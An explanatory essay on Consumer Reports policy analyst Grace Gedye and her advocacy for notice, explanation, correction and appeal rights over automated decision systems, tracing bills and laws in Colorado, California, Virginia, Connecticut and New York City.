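# Grace Gedye on consumer protection and state AI legislation

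## Gedye's work and the case for rules on automated decisions

Grace Gedye is a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, the US nonprofit best known for its product tests. She works on artificial intelligence, particularly software that companies use when they decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. She argues that the people affected by these decisions should know about the software, get reasons for the outcome, and be able to correct errors and appeal. She has made that case mainly to state legislatures.

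Gedye came to policy from journalism. According to Washington Monthly's *Grace Gedye* page, she was an editor at the magazine from 2018 to 2021. She then reported on economic and technology policy for CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation in California, on subjects from tax proposals to social media regulation. Consumer Reports' *Grace Gedye* page lists her current title as Policy Analyst, while her slides from October 2025 use "AI Policy Analyst". Consumer Reports was founded in 1936. Its *Who We Are* describes an organisation that tests products, surveys millions of consumers a year, reports on markets and campaigns for consumer rights. Gedye's testimony and letters on bills are part of that campaigning.

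### The basic terms

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment. The landlord passes her details to a screening company, whose software searches court and credit records and sends back a recommendation to accept or decline. That software is an automated decision system because it scores, ranks or recommends people, and someone uses the result to make, or help make, a decision about them. The screening company that built it is the developer, and the landlord who uses it on applicants is the deployer. This is a consequential decision because it affects whether she gets a home. The term also covers decisions about jobs, credit, insurance, education and health care.

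Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* mentions renters who sued the screening companies RentGrow and CoreLogic after discovering that the software had confused them with similarly named people who had criminal convictions. Such a mix-up can happen to anyone, but it would become algorithmic discrimination if the system's use led to unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful effect on one. This could happen if the name matching went wrong far more often for applicants of one ethnic origin.

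### The argument in four steps

Gedye has put her argument to different legislatures in nearly the same words. Consumer Reports' *Senate Business & Commerce Committee's Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is her testimony to Texas senators, dated 21 August. Consumer Reports' *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), which she signed a month later for members of the New York Assembly, adds a long list of recommendations. An institutional position paper from 2025, Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, names her as the contact and compresses the same case. It runs roughly as follows:

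1. Automated decision systems make errors and can be biased.
2. The people they assess rarely know that a company is using one.
3. Civil rights and consumer protection law already applies to these systems, but secrecy makes it hard to enforce.
4. Legislatures should therefore add duties to disclose the systems and to test them.

### Evidence of error and bias

The hiring examples that recur in Gedye's papers come from news stories published in 2018 and 2021. In October 2018, Quartz reported on a résumé screener that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. In July 2021, MIT Technology Review tested Curious Thing, a tool then on sale for assessing job interviews. The tester answered every question in German and received 6 out of 9 for competence in English. The 2025 position paper describes this as "high scores", which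 overstates the result. Neither story includes information on how common such failures are, and Gedye's testimony does not name the résumé screener's vendor or any employer that relied on the screener. The German test does show that a language assessment on the market could give a passable English score to answers spoken entirely in another language.

It is clearer how the bias arose in her third hiring example, a recruiting engine that Amazon developed. Amazon trained the engine on a decade of applications, most of them from men, and it learned to downgrade applications containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess captain". Amazon's own engineers found the fault, which supports Gedye's call for testing but also shows a company testing its product without a law requiring it.

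The hospital evidence is much stronger. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used program that selects patients with complex needs for extra help. Its developer had trained it to predict health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* qualifies these findings by noting that they rest on one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer's team later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The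 later version somewhat supports Gedye's case, since it shows that people with access to the data could find and fix the fault.

The position paper's other medical example is an unnamed sepsis predictor that it describes as only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin. The description fits the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, covering more than 900,000 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic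 had reported. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model, at standard settings, caught 33% of cases among admitted patients and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

This example is only partly out of date. Epic issued a new version in 2022, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old one at every site. The old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so comparing it to a coin is harsh, at least for the hospitals where it did best. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the new model flagged still did not have sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the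 original in August 2025. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the model on its own patients, which is close to what Gedye wants from deployers generally. The sepsis model is an odd fit for her subject, since it warns clinicians about a patient rather than deciding who gets access to something, but it is better evidence that a vendor's accuracy figures may not hold up elsewhere.

The newer material on hiring consists of allegations. *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, the October 2025 slides by Gedye and Matt Scherer, presents two cases. Scherer works on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit. The first case is a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplied its video interviews. It concerns an Intuit worker, identified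 as D.K., who sought promotion and asked for an accommodation in the automated interview but did not receive one. After being rejected, D.K. got feedback that included advice to "practice active listening". In the second case, Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiff describes applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. and receiving a rejection 55 minutes later. Workday replies that the suit has no merit, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. A hearing report from May (New York State Senate, 2026) still lists the Workday case as a class action alleging discrimination.

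Gedye and Scherer doubt that better models would resolve these worries, because they think the difficulty lies in the task. Following the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, they distinguish perception and text generation, where AI is improving fast, from the prediction of social outcomes, where it is not. Recruiters often disagree about who the best candidate is, and the same job may require different abilities at different companies. A hiring system therefore has no agreed right answer to train on, and it can pick up patterns of past prejudice at least as easily as signs of ability. The sepsis results are consistent with this, though they are limited evidence. Epic's model improved after the company redesigned it and each hospital tuned it to local records, but hospitals can check sepsis predictions against clinical criteria, and employers have no equivalent criteria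 for a "good employee".

A harder objection is that none of these examples compares the software with the people it replaces or assists. Amazon's engine learned its preference from a male-dominated applicant pool, and a human recruiter influenced by the same history might have done no better. *Employment* (2026), the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of a bill on workplace systems, also credits those systems with "beneficial efficiencies" before raising concerns about transparency and fairness. The objection is stronger against Gedye's case for extensive testing. Her case for giving reasons and correcting records still holds, because a person with someone else's criminal record on file has a grievance no matter how well the average landlord chooses tenants.

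### Secrecy and existing law

In a May 2024 Consumer Reports statement, Gedye described consumers as "totally in the dark" about the software behind decisions on housing, insurance, schools and jobs. That slightly overstates it, since applicants notice when a machine conducts their video interview, but the reasoning is sound, because they have no contact with a résumé screener. Gedye and Scherer point out that the ACLU could bring the HireVue complaint only because that product deals directly with applicants. They add that companies have reasons to keep quiet: the tools are unpopular, disclosure attracts regulators' attention, and some of the tools do not work.

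Human review is just as hard to see from outside. The slides cite an investigation of the health insurer Cigna, whose doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients received denials with a doctor's signature. The practice became known through internal documents and former executives. Cases that surface through leaks, lawsuits and reporting cannot yield an error rate, however, which limits Gedye's own evidence. Nobody can say how often these systems go wrong, in large part because of the secrecy she objects to.

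Gedye says in her testimony that there is "no exemption for AI" in discrimination law. Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, its March 2024 policy guide, lists the federal statutes that already apply, including the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people correct their credit reports. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act goes furthest, requiring lenders to give specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders may not use an algorithm if it is too complex for them to give such reasons. Gedye would extend this rule to every consequential decision, though she concedes that the notices lenders send are often inadequate in practice.

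Opponents may ask why a new statute is needed if existing law already applies. Gedye answers that a right is of little use to people who don't know it has been infringed. The renters who sued RentGrow and CoreLogic could do so because they had found out about the mix-up, but an applicant who hears only that the apartment went to someone else has nothing to take to a lawyer. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure but a weaker one for requiring testing, which needs separate support.

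That support comes from Consumer Reports' own work testing products. The organisation can take apart a washing machine it has bought, but it cannot buy a tenant screener, and the developer decides who gets access. Gedye noted in her testimony that Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements, and that terms of service and anti-hacking laws may deter others. Her New York recommendations therefore include independent testing before a product's release and regularly afterwards, access for vetted researchers, and a duty on companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms that work about as well. The recommendations include no cost estimate. Colorado put several of the disclosure duties into law in 2024. In May 2026 it repealed and reenacted the whole scheme with new requirements, as Legilist's *SB 189* (2026) records.

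### What Americans told Consumer Reports

Gedye also appeals to public opinion. In May 2024 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,022 adults for Consumer Reports. The strongest reaction was to a question about job interviews. It asked people to imagine submitting a video of themselves answering set questions, after which software would "screen your interview by grading your responses", and sometimes their facial movements as well. Of those who answered, 72% were uncomfortable, including 45% who were very uncomfortable, while 17% were comfortable and 10% were unsure.

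Between 66% and 69% of respondents were uncomfortable with banks using such tools "to determine if you qualify for a personal loan" and with their use "to screen you as a potential tenant". In both scenarios, 39% chose "very uncomfortable". Just under 60% were uncomfortable with hospitals using them "to help make diagnoses and a treatment plan for you".

Two further questions concerned a hypothetical program that had decided whether the respondent would get a job interview. On the first, 83% said they would want to know specifically what information about them it had used, 10% preferred not to know and 7% did not care. At least 75% of every demographic and political group wanted to know. On the second, 91% said they would want the chance to correct the data if the decision had rested partly on incorrect information, and 9% said no, the only other answer recorded. The question mentioned no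 drawback to saying yes, so the high share is perhaps unsurprising.

In a Consumer Reports press release, Gedye concluded that Americans want to understand these systems and correct their mistakes, and added that her organisation advocates rules that would let them do so. For a second, larger Consumer Reports survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), NORC questioned 4,073 adults in September and October 2025. Only 20% would be comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications. This result and the 2024 loan figure do not show a trend, because the questions differed. The 2025 question left out people to whom mortgages did not apply and offered no "unsure" option, and a mortgage is a bigger decision than a personal loan. When unsure respondents are excluded from the 2024 loan figure, discomfort rises to between 73% and 77%.

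People who have experienced automated decisions also respond differently from people imagining them. Among those who said they had experienced an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. Consumer Reports writes in its summary that a majority of those who notice AI in their financial dealings report negative experiences, but its chart shows that fewer than half answered negatively for every kind of encounter.

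The 2025 survey included the comparison that the 2024 survey lacked. Respondents imagined being refused a loan and said what explanation they would want if the decision had been made with AI, and if it had been made by people alone. The answers were similar, with 63% wanting a list of all the factors and their weights for the AI decision and 61% wanting one for the human decision. On consumer protections in general, 43% wanted the same level whether or not AI was involved, and 38% wanted more for AI. These results fit a rule like the one in credit law, which requires lenders to give reasons however they make their decisions, at least as well as they fit a statute about automated systems. They are more useful to Gedye as grounds for extending the credit rule to landlords and employers.

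Discomfort with AI decisions doesn't show which law is best, because it is compatible with a ban, a notice requirement, or leaving things alone until people get used to the technology. It also doesn't show how accurate a system is. The majorities in the surveys only partly match Gedye's proposals. In 2025, 77% thought consumers should be able to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters, a right that neither her 2024 testimony nor the 2025 position paper proposes. The surveys give firmer support to disclosure, since 92% of respondents agreed (74% strongly and 18% somewhat) that they want companies to tell them when AI is involved.

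In the survey, 57% of respondents did not believe that current laws adequately protect them from the risks of AI in finance. But when asked what would increase their trust, 50% picked a simple way to dispute decisions and 51% picked independent audits, while only 33% picked oversight by government agencies. Respondents could pick several options, so the low figure does not necessarily mean they opposed agency oversight. Someone who wants a right of appeal but has little faith in agencies may want a law that individuals can enforce themselves, or just a better complaints desk at the bank, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two.

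## The right to be told, to correct and to appeal: Colorado and California

Gedye's case for disclosure is based on four rights, each of which matters at a different point in a decision. A pre-use notice reaches people while they can still act on it. An applicant who learns that software will grade a video interview can ask for an accommodation, as the Intuit worker D.K. did, or apply elsewhere.

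In her New York testimony for Consumer Reports, Gedye said that an explanation given after an adverse decision should, at a minimum, let people tell whether the decision was based on inaccurate information. She said it should also include steps they could take to improve their outcome.

The right to correct lets a person fix the record that the software relied on. Federal law already gives people this right over their credit reports, but Consumer Reports notes that the law leaves out many other situations in which a business might rely on wrong information. The right is of little use without an explanation, because people have to know which fact was wrong. Correction doesn't help someone whose data were accurate but who got a bad decision from the software. That person needs an appeal, in which somebody reconsiders the decision.

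Gedye wrote the March 2024 policy guide with Justin Brookman, her organisation's director of technology policy, according to a footnote in Consumer Reports' *Comment Letter on Treasury RFI on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024). Consumer Reports' summary of the guide lists disclosure and explanation among its key proposals, but not correction or appeal. In its August 2025 position paper, Consumer Reports asks for all four. It also calls for testing in both documents, which helps people who never learn that a system has assessed them.

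A right to opt out lets a person refuse the software in advance instead of contesting its result. Gedye discussed it in December 2023, in Consumer Reports' *What to Know about California’s Proposed Rules for Automated Decision-making Tech*. California's privacy agency had drafted rules that would let people opt out of automated decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, and of profiling in places such as malls and stadiums. She approved of the draft covering tools that merely assist a human, because people can end up "rubber-stamping machine recommendations".

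That worry applies to appeals too, because a reviewer who defers to the score adds nothing. Opting out helps only if the company offers a decent alternative, and a job applicant may reasonably fear that refusing the screener will put her at the bottom of the pile. Coalitions that Consumer Reports joined still kept asking for an opt-out in California.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first state law to grant all four rights across many kinds of decision. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision in any of eight areas, from employment and housing to legal services. Deployers had to notify people before the decision and describe the system in plain language. If the decision went against them, deployers had to tell them the principal reasons, how much the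 system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. People could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

The act also gave companies duties that applied even if nobody complained. Developers and deployers owed a duty of care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the measures used to judge its performance, any known risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment on certain conditions, but they still had to give people the notices.

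These assessments fell well short of the independent testing in the policy guide. A deployer could assess itself. The attorney general could demand to see the assessment, but the act exempted it from Colorado's open records law, so rejected applicants and outside researchers could not have used that law to read it.

When Colorado's bill passed, Gedye called it "a step in the right direction" in Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, but said it would need aggressive enforcement. She added that the real test would come years later, when it was clear whether consumers could easily use their new rights. At the signing, she said loopholes needed closing.

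In its press release, Consumer Reports objected to broad trade secret protections and to an exemption for AI that performs a "narrow procedural task", which the act did not define. Companies might argue that screening out résumés is such a task. The act's wording gives this worry some support, because calculators, spreadsheets and similar technologies lost their exemption if they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, while the exemption for narrow procedural tasks had no such condition.

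Consumer Reports then joined 12 other organisations in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America. The groups wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the explanation and the appeal to a human. They also asked for a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, explanations that people could act on, and tests of whether a system measures what it is supposed to. They criticised "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defences that would let companies escape accountability.

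By 2025 the advocates were mostly defending the existing law. Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law*, a two-page brief issued with allies, urged legislators to reject any delay and make only narrow changes. These included clearer notices, a fix for the procedural task loophole and removing the rebuttable presumption that a company which followed the act had used reasonable care. The brief also cited the defence for companies that find and cure their own violations as evidence that the law put only a light burden on business. This is a sensible argument to make to nervous legislators, but it retreats somewhat from the earlier letter, which had complained about such defences.

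### Delay and replacement

When Polis signed the bill, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry made the same complaint. The more telling criticism came from Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), delivered to a state senate committee, he recommended a one-year delay unless legislators could fix the law before their session ended.

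Weiser suggested that deployers might start by disclosing their use of AI in consequential decisions, without having to carry out costly impact assessments. He thought developers should do that work and start-ups should be exempt. He also warned that policing every deployer would create a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

Weiser is probably right that a small landlord cannot usefully audit a tenant-screening tool. But a developer's own tests can miss differences in how a product performs from one deployer to another. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed differently across health systems. Requiring developers to test the product and large deployers to check it on their own records would have met much of his objection.

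The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and a special session that August only postponed it to 30 June 2026. A working group convened by Polis drafted a replacement. A federal lawsuit led to a pause in enforcement, though Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that the pause was not a ruling on the merits.

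Weiser had complained that the 2024 bill moved too quickly, but the public process for its replacement was also quick. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, the Senate gave final approval by 34 votes to 1 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody can apply Gedye's test of whether consumers could easily use it.

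### What survived

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It keeps a version of all four individual rights and drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk management programmes. Deployers no longer have to tell the attorney general about discrimination they discover. Existing discrimination law still applies, and developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

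The two acts are easiest to compare through an example. Suppose a Colorado logistics company with 200 employees uses a vendor's software to score applications for a supervisor's job. The software misreads one woman's résumé and records two years of experience instead of twelve. Her score is low, and the company turns her down.

| Stage | Under the 2024 act | Under the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | The company assesses the system for discrimination and runs a risk programme. | The company has no duty to assess the system. The vendor supplies documentation. |
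| Application | The company notifies her directly and describes the system and its purpose. | A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. |
| Rejection | She gets the principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data. | Within 30 days she gets a description of the decision and the system's role. She can ask for the system's name and the categories and sources of data. |
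| Correction | She can correct wrong personal data. | She can request her data and correct factual errors, but not the score itself. |
| Appeal | She can appeal, with human review if technically feasible. | She can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". |

Compared with the 2024 act, the 2026 act weakens the applicant's position most at the rejection stage. The 2024 act would have required the company to give its main reason, and she would have spotted the mistake as soon as she read "too little experience". The 2026 act does not expressly require reasons, so the company could perhaps write only that software scored the applications and that it rejected those below a cut-off. She would then discover the error only by asking for her data.

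That fits poorly with a supporter's argument for the bill, quoted in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, that people refused a job or a home deserve to know "what criteria went into that decision". The attorney general's rules may narrow the gap. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* records that his office filed a draft in August 2026. The office must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

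Her position on appeal is more mixed. The 2024 act would have made human review hard to refuse, because having a person read a rejected résumé is nearly always technically feasible. The 2026 wording lets employers consider cost, so an employer with thousands of rejected applicants could argue that reviewing each application again is not commercially reasonable, a phrase the act does not define.

If the applicant does get a review, the 2026 act sets a higher standard for it. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the primary evidence (here, the résumé) and not default to the software's output. This definition, which the 2024 act lacked, addresses much of Gedye's worry about rubber-stamping. But neither act requires the company to hold the job open, so it may be gone by the time of the review.

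The new act also largely leaves out medical care, one of the four areas Gedye emphasises. Hospitals and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are exempt from most of the act except when they hire people or decide who qualifies for financial help. Patients get a general notice that the organisation uses advanced technologies.

Enforcement also looks thin. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights, and the legislature gave that office $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Consumer Reports had asked in its 2025 position paper for either a private right of action or well-funded state enforcement, and this budget hardly seems to provide the latter.

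Neither Gedye nor Consumer Reports appears to have made a public statement on SB 26-189. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) regretted the loss of "many important safety and testing requirements", but lenders still find the act too broad. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026) describes the act's requirements as substantially broader than those of comparable laws.

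### California's two bills

California legislators considered a more demanding version of the same idea. In February 2024 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments of automated decision tools. That April, Consumer Reports and 14 other organisations took a "support, if amended" position in Consumer Reports' letter *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). The letter lists the organisations' names but not Gedye's.

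Their first objection was that the bill covered only tools designed to make a decision or be a "controlling factor" in it. A developer could avoid coverage by putting a disclaimer in its marketing, and a deployer could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. They also found the individual rights too weak. The bill required only a vague description of the tool before a decision and no explanation afterwards, and it let people opt out only of decisions made solely by software.

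The letter is most detailed on impact assessments. The signatories wanted independent auditors with full access to the system and no financial ties to the company. They wanted the audit to check whether the attributes a tool uses are relevant to the decision, which would have caught the résumé screener that favoured people named Jared. They also pointed out that an employer that started using a tool on 3 January 2025 could have waited until 2 January 2026 to assess it, by which time it might have rejected a year's worth of applicants.

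Consumer Reports announced that it now supported the bill because Bauer-Kahan had accepted some of these requests. She had removed the loophole in the definition and extended coverage to tools capable of influencing an outcome. She had also added a fuller pre-use notice, an explanation after the decision, a right to correct personal data and a ban on using a tool once an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. The announcement does not list independent auditors or a right to sue among the changes, though the letter had asked for both. Consumer Reports seems to have decided that the individual rights and wider coverage were worth supporting without them, though it said the bill should be strengthened further.

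The bill did not become law. Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which combined testing with notice, explanation, correction, appeal and a right to opt out. Gedye signed the supporting letter, although EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) misspells her name as "Grace Geyde". The letter says an independent third party would verify the tests, a check that the 2024 coalition had sought and Colorado's law had lacked. EPIC (2025) reported that the Assembly passed the bill on 3 June 2025.

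Business groups objected to the scope and cost of AB 1018. The California Chamber of Commerce labelled it a "cost driver" in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) and complained that it covered lower-risk systems as well as high-risk ones. In a letter published by the technology trade group TechNet (2025), opponents asked that, at a minimum, businesses with 100 employees or fewer be exempt. Small business owners argued in the Connected Commerce Council's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that the duties would fall on the companies that make their AI tools, and that those companies would raise prices.

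Public bodies had similar complaints. In the California Legislature's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)*, the State Water Board estimated that compliance would probably cost it millions of dollars a year, partly because the definition of an automated decision system might include Excel workbooks. Better drafting could have fixed the definition. Colorado's 2026 act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning, and its 2024 act had already exempted small deployers from impact assessments. The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, because independent testing costs money and the position paper does not estimate how much.

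The bill failed despite amendments. After Bauer-Kahan revised it on 5 September 2025, the Judicial Council of California, which governs the state's courts, still asked senators to vote no unless the bill excluded the judicial branch (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). A week after the revision, Bauer-Kahan paused the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with the governor's office and others, a step her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) described as "not a retreat". An amendment on 21 August 2026 added an exemption linked to HIPAA, but the bill then missed the Senate's end-of-session deadline, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

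California does have rules from its privacy agency, but the agency narrowed them too. Gedye had welcomed a draft in 2023. Consumer Reports later warned that the ambiguous term "key factor" would encourage companies to withhold information about their systems, and complained that the May 2025 draft narrowed the scope much further. The agency adopted the rules later that year. Consumer Reports acknowledges in its position paper that they resemble Colorado's 2024 law in some respects, but says they apply to "far fewer uses of the technology".

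## Which systems are covered and who is liable: Virginia and Connecticut

A legislature can weaken the rights to notice, correction and appeal without removing them from a bill, either by defining the covered systems so narrowly that few companies have to comply or by making violations cost companies so little that they ignore the law. Gedye has focused much of her effort on these provisions because she thinks they determine whether the rights have any effect.

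Gedye took the argument to a national audience in April 2024, in a Politico article with Matt Scherer. Legislators in at least 10 states had introduced closely related bills on automated decisions, and the two were disappointed by the bills' "industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement. Many of the bills covered only systems "specifically developed" to be a "controlling" or "substantial" factor in a decision. In *The limits of state AI legislation*, Robertson quotes their warning that a company could escape such a law by stating in fine print that its product needs human supervision. They wanted the law to cover any program that could alter the outcome of an important decision. They also wanted it to let people sue or, at a minimum, to be enforced by a well-funded agency that could impose stiff fines.

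Calling the bills "industry-friendly" describes their text and does not establish who wrote it. Lobbyists helped shape Virginia's bill. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that its sponsor, Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, worked on it for over a year with "tens and tens of stakeholders". Maldonado told a committee that each had got something out of the bill and failed to get something into it. Verizon supported the amended version. But advocates had access too, and Consumer Reports met the sponsor of Connecticut's bill, Senator James Maroney, several times before the 2025 session.

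### When a score counts

On 11 February 2025, Gedye signed a letter telling a Virginia Senate committee that Consumer Reports (2025) opposed House Bill 2094 unless legislators amended it. On 26 February, she signed another in which Consumer Reports (2025) offered to support Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 if legislators amended it. The letters share many objections, often word for word. Consumer Reports probably took a harsher position on Virginia's bill because it defines covered systems more narrowly.

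Suppose a screening company scores an apartment applicant 58 out of 100. The landlord also looks at her income and references, says all three count equally, and turns her down. In its brochure, the screening company says the score "assists" landlords.

| Wording | What brings the system within the law | The landlord's score |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's bill | The developer specifically intended the system to make the decision autonomously or be a substantial factor in it, meaning its "principal basis". | Probably outside the law |
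| Connecticut's bill | The system's output alters the outcome. | Depends on what the landlord would have done without the score |
| Gedye's proposal | The output comes from an AI system, assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. | Covered |

Virginia's wording lets both companies argue that the law doesn't apply to them. The developer can point to its brochure as evidence of what it intended, and the landlord can say that the score was one of three equal factors and so wasn't the principal basis for the decision. The best argument in Gedye's letter is that a landlord who reaches that conclusion doesn't have to tell the applicant about the score, so neither the applicant nor the attorney general learns that there is a conclusion to challenge. Gedye also noticed that the bill required a pre-use notice only when a system was used "to interact with a consumer". A rental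 applicant deals with the landlord and doesn't use the software, so she might have received no notice even from a landlord who accepted that the law applied.

In Connecticut the question would be whether the landlord would have accepted her without the score. Gedye wrote that even someone closely involved in a decision might struggle to answer that, and an attorney general would find it harder still. The bill also excluded some output that a human had helped to produce. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), the April 2025 version excluded output if that person meaningfully considered the data and could change the output. So if an employee of the screening company had checked court records by hand, the bill might not have covered the score. Gedye objected that people tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they suspect a malfunction.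 But the April definition expressly included recommendations "used as a basis" for a decision, and a lawyer for the applicant could have argued that this covered her score.

Under Gedye's wording, which she noted would match Colorado's 2024 law, no one has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Its weakness is that it would also cover tools such as an AI-written summary of the applicant's references, which would assist in the decision and could tip a close case. Such breadth is easy to defend when the duty is to send a notice, but harder when every covered tool needs an impact assessment. A state could use a broad definition for notices and a narrower one for testing, though neither letter proposes this.

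Both bills also exempted systems by the task they perform. A text of Virginia's bill published by the General Assembly exempts any system intended to perform a "narrow procedural task", improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in decisions, or perform a preparatory task. The drafters presumably had in mind procedural tasks like sorting incoming mail, but the bill, like Colorado's 2024 act, left "narrow procedural task" undefined, so a company could claim that it covered sorting applicants into "promising" and "other". The exemption for preparatory tasks looks at least as dangerous, because a score that a landlord reads before deciding is preparatory. Gedye wanted Virginia to cut all four exemptions, pointing out that the bill already exempted spell-checkers, spreadsheets and databases by name.

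Connecticut's legislators largely fixed this problem in their April version. It exempted narrow tasks only if they posed a limited risk of algorithmic discrimination, and a listed technology lost its exemption if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Coverage therefore depended on how the bill defined "substantial factor."

### Evidence from New York City

Gedye's evidence that such wording matters comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers who use certain hiring software must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. The law applies when software "substantially assists" a decision. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research*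 gives the example of an employer that analyses candidates' voices with AI but treats a couple of other factors as equally important. The law does not cover that employer, just as the landlord would not be covered in Virginia.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, measured what employers had posted a few months after the law took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 Cornell students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, the figures were 14 and 12. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent to applicants afterwards. Consumer Reports is not neutral about this study, because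 one of its employees co-authored it and the organisation sent the follow-up emails to employers.

In her Virginia letter, Gedye wrote that the researchers attributed the low figures partly to the definition. The researchers were more cautious, listing seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, including that the employer used no such software, had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had posted the document somewhere obscure. They coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This fits Gedye's explanation, but employers with no hiring software would give the same answer.

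Weak enforcement is a rival explanation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When they made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the agency. A better definition would not have fixed either failure. However, the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which is the circular problem Gedye described in Virginia.

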